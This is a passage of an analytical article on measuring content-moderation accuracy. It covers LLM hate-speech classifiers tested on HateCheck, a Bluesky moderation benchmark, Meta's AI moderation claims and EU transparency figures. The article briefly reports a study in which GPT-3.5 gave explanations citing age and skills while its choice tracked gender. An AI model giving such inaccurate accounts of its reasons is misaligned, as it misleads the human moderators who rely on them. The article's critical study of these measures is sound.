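The patterns can also misclassify a reason. For example, "Attacks an individual for being a woman" would count as treating the statement as personal because it contains "an individual". The article reports no check of the patterns against human judgment.

Even a correctly sorted reason may not have caused the label. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still did so 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender. Wang and Song's prompt also listed the label before the reason, so a model that answered in that order chose its label before writing the reason.

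GLM's answers show that a model may give a reason for one label and not apply it to another. GLM labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful, and its stated reason was that the threat was aimed at an individual. But all four models, including GLM, labelled "She should be killed" as hateful, although HateCheck labels it not hateful because it attacks a person without reference to a protected group. If GLM had applied its stated reason consistently, it would have labelled both sentences not hateful.

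Wang and Song acknowledge that the reasons in a model's output may not reveal the causes of its decisions, and they treat the reasons as stated criteria. Stated criteria are still useful where human moderators read and rely on them. The excess error doesn't depend on the reasons.

### Adding a definition

The original prompt asked for a label without defining hate speech. Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, but this did not reliably close the gap. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely moved. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have removed most of its gap or none of it.

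The definition did change how Hy4 handled immigrants. It lists "national or ethnic origin" but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 statements it had caught before, and its reasons included the fact that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin.

Wang and Song tried only this short definition. A longer codebook might have worked better, as it did for the human coders in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

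### False alarms and the make-up of the test

On the 96 harmless templates that all groups share, GLM wrongly flagged statements about Black people more often than those about other groups, by 3.6 points (0.2 to 7.8). The gap appeared larger without the control for wording, when GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group.

Most of the raw gap came from the choice of test cases. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) reports between 106 and 178 harmless HateCheck cases per group, and the extra cases in the larger sets are often difficult. The 125 cases about Black people include 19 with a reclaimed slur, while the cases about immigrants include none. GLM flagged 8 of those 19 (42%) and 5 of the other 106 (5%).

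This explains the difference between groups, but the eight flags are still mistakes. A platform that used GLM would remove friendly posts in which Black users use the word among themselves. The control shows that the model makes these mistakes because it mishandles reclaimed slurs, and hardly at all because it tends to flag mentions of Black people in general. Developers would need different remedies for the two faults.

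Some models wrongly flagged sentences that quote hate to condemn it, whichever group the sentence named. MiniMax made this mistake on 27 of 173 such sentences. Its accuracy of 84% is still far above Perspective's 15.6% in 2020.

### When another group changes the meaning

Swapping the group named in a sentence tests invariance only if the correct label stays the same. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give the counterexample of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but rarely use the second that way. Garg and colleagues expected such cases mainly among toxic sentences, because a stereotype or an attack may fit only one group, so they concentrated on non-toxic sentences.

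This objection is strongest for hateful sentences, which Wang and Song's main finding concerns. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, and a man who threatens to murder "that woman" may be angry with her for reasons unrelated to her sex. But "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic the speaker did not need to mention. A careful human coder might therefore label the two threats differently, although HateCheck labels both hateful.

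The objection can't account for all the misses. Hy4 also cleared "Women are just so sickening", which refers to no individual, though it labelled the same sentence hateful for every other group. HateCheck's coders checked the versions about women, and at least four of the five agreed with each label that remained in the test. Wang and Song don't report how many of the missed templates refer to a particular person, so the share of misses that this ambiguity explains is unknown.

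### What a failure refutes and a pass leaves open

A failed functional test can refute a general claim. On about 30 templates, Hy4 missed the statement about women but caught the same statement about other groups. If a developer claims that Hy4 applies one standard to every group, these results are strong evidence against the claim, because neither the wording nor the sampling differs. The size of the gap is less certain, because Wang and Song used one basic prompt and the experiments on question design suggest that other prompts could give larger or smaller gaps.

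A pass supports only the claim that the classifier lacks this weakness on these sentences. *HateCheck* calls this negative predictive power, and warns against treating good results as proof of a general ability. MiniMax's even treatment of women doesn't show how it treats Jews or older people, whom the test leaves out. Results in English don't carry over to other languages either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the tests to languages of Southeast Asia.

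Templates are also short and generic, and they omit the specific things people say about particular groups. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, used GPT-3.5 to write more varied sentences for the same functions. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, did worse on the new sentences for 10 of the 13 hateful functions they compared. It missed "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure", although it got over 90% of HateCheck's cases right on most of the simplest functions. Real posts are probably harder still, given the gap between results on functional tests and on the random day of tweets.

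A developer can even make a classifier pass HateCheck by training it on HateCheck's own cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT on tweets and then on half of the HateCheck cases. The extra training made the model much more accurate on the cases held back but lowered its F1 on tweets. In one tweet, a user had asked for a scholarship and put a space between every letter. The model gave this tweet a 98% chance of being harmless before the extra training and about 1% afterwards. In HateCheck, spaced-out letters appear only in hateful sentences, so the model had learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

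## Error rates that platforms report

To find out how well a platform enforces its rules, someone has to code a sample of its posts under those rules and compare the result with what the platform did. Outsiders can seldom do this, because they see neither a random sample of the posts nor the decisions. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, is an exception. It publishes a stream of all its posts and another of the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used both streams for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

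### One model on four samples

The benchmark ModerationBench has four samples of 1,000 posts each. Two of the researchers who built it independently coded every post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's published definitions, and they or a third researcher settled the disagreements. "Unsafe" covers not only hate speech but also sexual images, graphic violence, self-harm, threats and rudeness.

The team then gave the posts to several language models that can also read images. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3.5, which did best on the random posts. The last column shows the score a program would get by flagging every post.

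| Sample | Coded unsafe | Labelled by Bluesky | F1, Gemini 3.5 | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Posts Bluesky had already labelled | 83.7% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unlabelled posts that resemble labelled ones | 34.6% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Posts by verified organisations | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Gemini 3.5's F1 score on random posts is much better evidence that it can tell unsafe posts from safe ones than its far higher score on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Of the labelled posts, 83.7% are unsafe, so a program that flagged all of them would have a precision of 0.837, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91. Gemini's F1 is only 0.01 higher. On the random posts, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.05, and Gemini scores 0.60.

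Only the random sample allows a fair comparison with Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's recall is 1 on the posts it had labelled and 0 on the unlabelled ones because of how the researchers chose the posts. The third sample shows that Bluesky leaves some unsafe posts unlabelled, but it can't be used to estimate how many, because the researchers picked those posts for their resemblance to ones already labelled.

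### A recall based on two dozen posts

In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% is 27 posts. Gemini 3.5's recall of 0.67 on those 27 has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 18 percentage points, so its true recall could be between about 0.5 and 0.85. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had a recall of 0.58, which means it caught two or three fewer posts than Gemini 3.5.

The figures for Bluesky's own system are inconsistent. The paper reports that the system labelled 0.6% of the random posts, which is six posts, with a precision of 1.00. If all six were among the 27 unsafe posts, its recall would be 6/27, or 0.22. The published recall is 0.12, which no whole number of posts out of 27 would give. Another table in the paper has Bluesky flagging 0.3% of the random posts.

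Most likely, a dozen posts dropped out before the scoring. All the published recalls and flagging rates for this sample fit a set of 988 posts, of which 24 were unsafe and Bluesky had labelled three (3/24 = 0.125). The missing posts therefore include three unsafe ones and three that Bluesky had labelled, which are probably the same three.

This affects the main result, that Gemini 3.5's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's (0.60 against 0.22). With the missing posts restored, Bluesky's F1 would be about 0.36, and Gemini 3.5's would be between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how many of the three posts it caught. Gemini 3.5 would still be well ahead, but its score would be less than twice Bluesky's.

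The reference labels are also less certain than the reported agreement suggests. Majumdar and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, but that is for all four samples together, and about 30% of those posts are unsafe. In the random sample, the two coders initially disagreed about 31 posts, more than the 27 finally labelled "unsafe". Even if both coders had marked all 27 as unsafe from the start, kappa for this sample would be only about 0.62, and it would be lower if some of the 27 were among the disputed posts.

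### Moderation by written policy

A classifier trained on coded posts learns the rules indirectly, from the labels, whereas a language model can be given the rules themselves. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's, more than a human moderator can keep in mind while judging a post.

Researchers divided Bluesky's policy into three parts and tested models with different combinations of them. The parts were a one-sentence definition of each label, community guidelines that give the reasons for the rules, and detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human coders did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%.

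When the instructions changed, 95% to 96% of a model's labels stayed the same. But when fewer than 3% of posts are unsafe, changing a few labels in a hundred can halve the number of flags. For the same reason, measured prevalence is sensitive to prompt design, as in the experiments with 3,000 tweets.

Examples worked about as well as rules for the best model, Gemini 3.5. Its F1 on random posts was 0.59 when the researchers replaced the detailed rules with ten typical posts per label. With examples, Gemma 4, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, missed fewer unsafe posts but flagged more safe ones. Going by the published rates, it flagged 38 posts with the written policy, including 16 of the 24 unsafe ones, and 70 posts with the examples, including 22 of the unsafe ones. Its F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47, though a platform with enough reviewers to check 70 posts might prefer the examples.

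Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe text and images, did badly on random posts, with an F1 of 0.14 under its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model it was built from scored 0.44, so adding the policy closed only about a third of the gap.

A written policy can also be read in different ways. Gemma 4 labelled a crude insult to Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it as merely rude. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in cases like this, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27).

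### The rules that outsiders can't read

Bluesky automates its labels for sexual images, gore and self-harm. A commercial service called Hive scores each image, and Bluesky's published code turns the scores into labels. People apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they follow. Majumdar and colleagues had to write a substitute policy. They used a language model to rewrite Hive's documentation as policy for the automated labels, and took phrases from Bluesky's transparency report for the labels that people apply.

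The recall of 0.12 is therefore the share of posts these researchers judged unsafe that Bluesky had labelled. If Bluesky leaves up a post calling a politician a clown, it may be that no moderator saw it, or that a moderator cleared it under an internal rule exempting insults to public figures. The benchmark counts both cases as misses, but only the first is an error by Bluesky's own standard. Similarly, the 16.3% of labelled posts that the coders considered safe may have been labelled correctly under Bluesky's rules. Most of the coders' disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats, where Bluesky's internal rules would have helped most.

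### Meta's 13% fewer mistakes

Readers must take much more on trust when companies publish neither their posts nor their decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been shifting content review to language models. The models replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

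In November 2026 The Guardian reported complaints from Meta employees that the company's new moderation systems take down harmless posts and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta rejected the criticism and cited its "latest tests", in which the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

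Both percentages had already appeared in the Financial Times report, which The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) dates to a Thursday in late June. Five months later, either new tests gave exactly the same results or Meta was still quoting the old ones.

The percentages also have no baseline, and "mistakes" can mean several things. Suppose that in a test, human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 990 posts rightly. How many it removes wrongly depends on what Meta counted:

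| What fell by 13% | Violating posts in the test | Wrong removals by the model | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong removals | any number | 87 | 91.9% |
| Share of removals that are wrong | any number | 94 | 91.3% |
| Wrong removals plus missed violations | 1,000 | 164 | 85.8% |
| Wrong removals plus missed violations | 2,000 | 34 | 96.7% |

In the third row, people miss 100 violations and wrongly remove 100 posts, which makes 200 mistakes. The model makes 174 mistakes: it misses ten violations and wrongly removes 164 posts, so users would see 64% more wrong removals. Meta's wording suggests one of the first two readings, in which users are better off, but the company hasn't published a definition.

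To judge the claim, a reader would also need to know:

- how Meta chose the test posts, and how many there were in each language and policy area.
- which rules the people and the models applied, and whether both had the same version and saw the same context.
- who decided the correct answers, how often those people agreed, and whether they knew which decisions came from a model.
- which people the models competed against, and how long they had for each post.

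In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than existing methods. Experienced reviewers are a sensible choice for this comparison, but the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The test can't reveal mistakes that the experienced reviewers share with those who decided the appeals.

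A platform can always reduce wrong removals by flagging fewer posts, or find more violations by flagging more. Meta claims to have done both at once, as shown in the first two rows. This counts in its favour because it takes a system that better separates violating posts from permitted ones, at least among the posts in the test.

An average can also hide large differences between categories. Meta reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI systems cut mistakes by more than 60% and caught over twice as many violations as people did. If the 13% average includes that category, some other categories must have improved by less than 13% or got worse. The employees' complaints and the average could therefore both be accurate. The complaints come from unnamed insiders and include no counts, so they can't show how common the problem is either.

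### Four error rates from one company

Meta has published several figures for wrongful enforcement in the past two years, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Share that was wrong | Period | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | December 2024 | removals, leaving out large spam attacks |
| under 0.1% | third quarter of 2025 | everything posted on Facebook and Instagram |
| 4% | second half of 2025 | decisions by Facebook's automated systems, as reported under EU law |
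| about 9% | end of the first half of 2026 | content on Facebook that Meta acted against |

The figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and from its filing under the EU's Digital Services Act. They vary mostly because their denominators differ. If 9% of removals are wrong, wrong removals are still less than 0.1% of everything posted as long as the platform removes no more than about 1.1% of it. A user who wants to know whether a removal was justified needs the error rate among removals, because wrong removals as a share of everything posted mostly reflect how little content Meta removes.

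Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company arrives at the global figure. Meta samples content it has acted against, has people label it as violating or not, and calculates the share that violated its rules. Two people may label an item, and a third breaks ties. The measure covers "the majority of enforcement actions". This is a proper estimate of precision, with a 95% interval for sampling error, but Meta doesn't state how often the labellers agree. Precision also doesn't cover posts that Meta should have removed but left up.

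Changes in labelling can substantially alter measured prevalence. At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that contained nudity or sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. The company also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models enforce the rules and label the samples, the estimate will miss violating posts that both misclassify as harmless.

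### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on any automated moderation they use, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy indicators down by official language. These platforms report twice a year and other services report once a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*.

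Since July 2025 platforms have had to collect data for a common template. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out that the template requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content" and the method behind each figure. But it doesn't specify what data accuracy should be computed from. The wording is also awkward for recall, because recall depends on violating posts that the system did not remove.

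Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports under the new template, for the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. They make it possible to work out what share of the items in each platform's test must have broken the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

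The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes (misses plus false alarms) per violating item.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
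| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible (145%) |

Facebook and TikTok can't have used comparable samples. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary content, little of which breaks the rules. TikTok's figures imply that almost everything in its sample broke the rules, as one would expect if the company tested its system mainly on posts that the system or moderators had already picked out. A system with a recall of 0.938 on such posts could still miss most violations elsewhere. Concluding from these figures that TikTok finds nearly twice as large a share of violations as Facebook would be the same mistake as comparing the 0.92 and the 0.60 on ModerationBench.

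YouTube's reported recall would mean that its system found about one violation in 670, yet its separate recall figure for advertisements is 0.9996. The gap more likely comes from different ways of counting misses than from such a large difference in performance. Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no decisions, because that precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least about 0.89.

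Facebook's accuracy of 1.0000 is unimpressive because violations are so rare. If one item in 1,000 broke the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would miss nearly half of the violations and still have an accuracy of 99.95%.

Platforms also broke the figures down differently. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, so a figure for Belgium can't show whether a system works worse in Dutch than in French.

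### What overturned decisions can show

The easiest way for a platform to report accuracy is to count every removal as correct unless it was reversed on appeal. Agarwal and colleagues consider this the definition that the law most readily permits. Reported accuracy then depends on how many users appeal and how willing the platform is to reverse its decisions.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 90,000 of them wrongly, and users get 30,000 of those restored. Precision is 91%, but the share of removals not overturned, which the platform reports as its accuracy, is 97%. If the platform then makes its appeal form so tedious that users get only 15,000 posts restored, its reported accuracy rises to 98.5% while precision stays at 91%. According to Dupré, Meta employees told The Guardian that it has become harder for users to get a wrong decision fixed. If so, reversals could fall without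 any fall in mistakes.

Successful appeals still give a minimum error rate for removals. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that aims to keep wrongful removals to 3% or less, and reverses 47,000 out of a million removals after appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform missed its target regardless of who appealed. Some reversals may instead be goodwill gestures or reflect new evidence, but these would have to make up more than 36% of reversals to bring the minimum down to 3%.

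User reports set a similar upper limit on recall. If the platform removed a million posts and later, because of user reports, took down another 140,000 that it had first left up, its recall can't be above 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. This holds only if the million includes violating posts removed by every route, including account suspensions and the main classifier.

A low number of reversals on appeal doesn't prove that a system works well. If the model and the person reviewing the appeal misread a dialect in the same way, the removal stands and the error isn't counted. A check based on reversals also gives less protection to people who seldom appeal. It requires the platform to set a target in advance, which the Digital Services Act doesn't make platforms do. Agarwal and colleagues present the method as theory and have not tested it on any platform's records.

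### Reasons for leaving details out

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms give no clear method for the statistics in their transparency reports. Some gaps have practical explanations. Snapchat said it reported by country because it doesn't generally track the language of content and some content has none. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that Pinterest gave no breakdown at all because most of its content is pictures. Agarwal and colleagues note that labelling fresh samples is a recurring expense, and that the samples don't cover categories with few removals.

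A stronger argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed rules helps people evade them. Bluesky's published code applies the self-harm label when Hive's score reaches 0.96, so someone with access to Hive could adjust a picture until it scored 0.95. This is a reason to keep thresholds private, and perhaps some of the moderators' rules.

The risk of helping spammers evade a filter is a poor reason for a company to withhold how many posts it tested, how it chose them or how often its labellers agreed. Agarwal and colleagues want any published check to include the number of decisions, how many of them users could appeal, how many the platform reversed, and the sampling and counting rules. A spammer would learn little from any of these about how to get a particular post past the filter.
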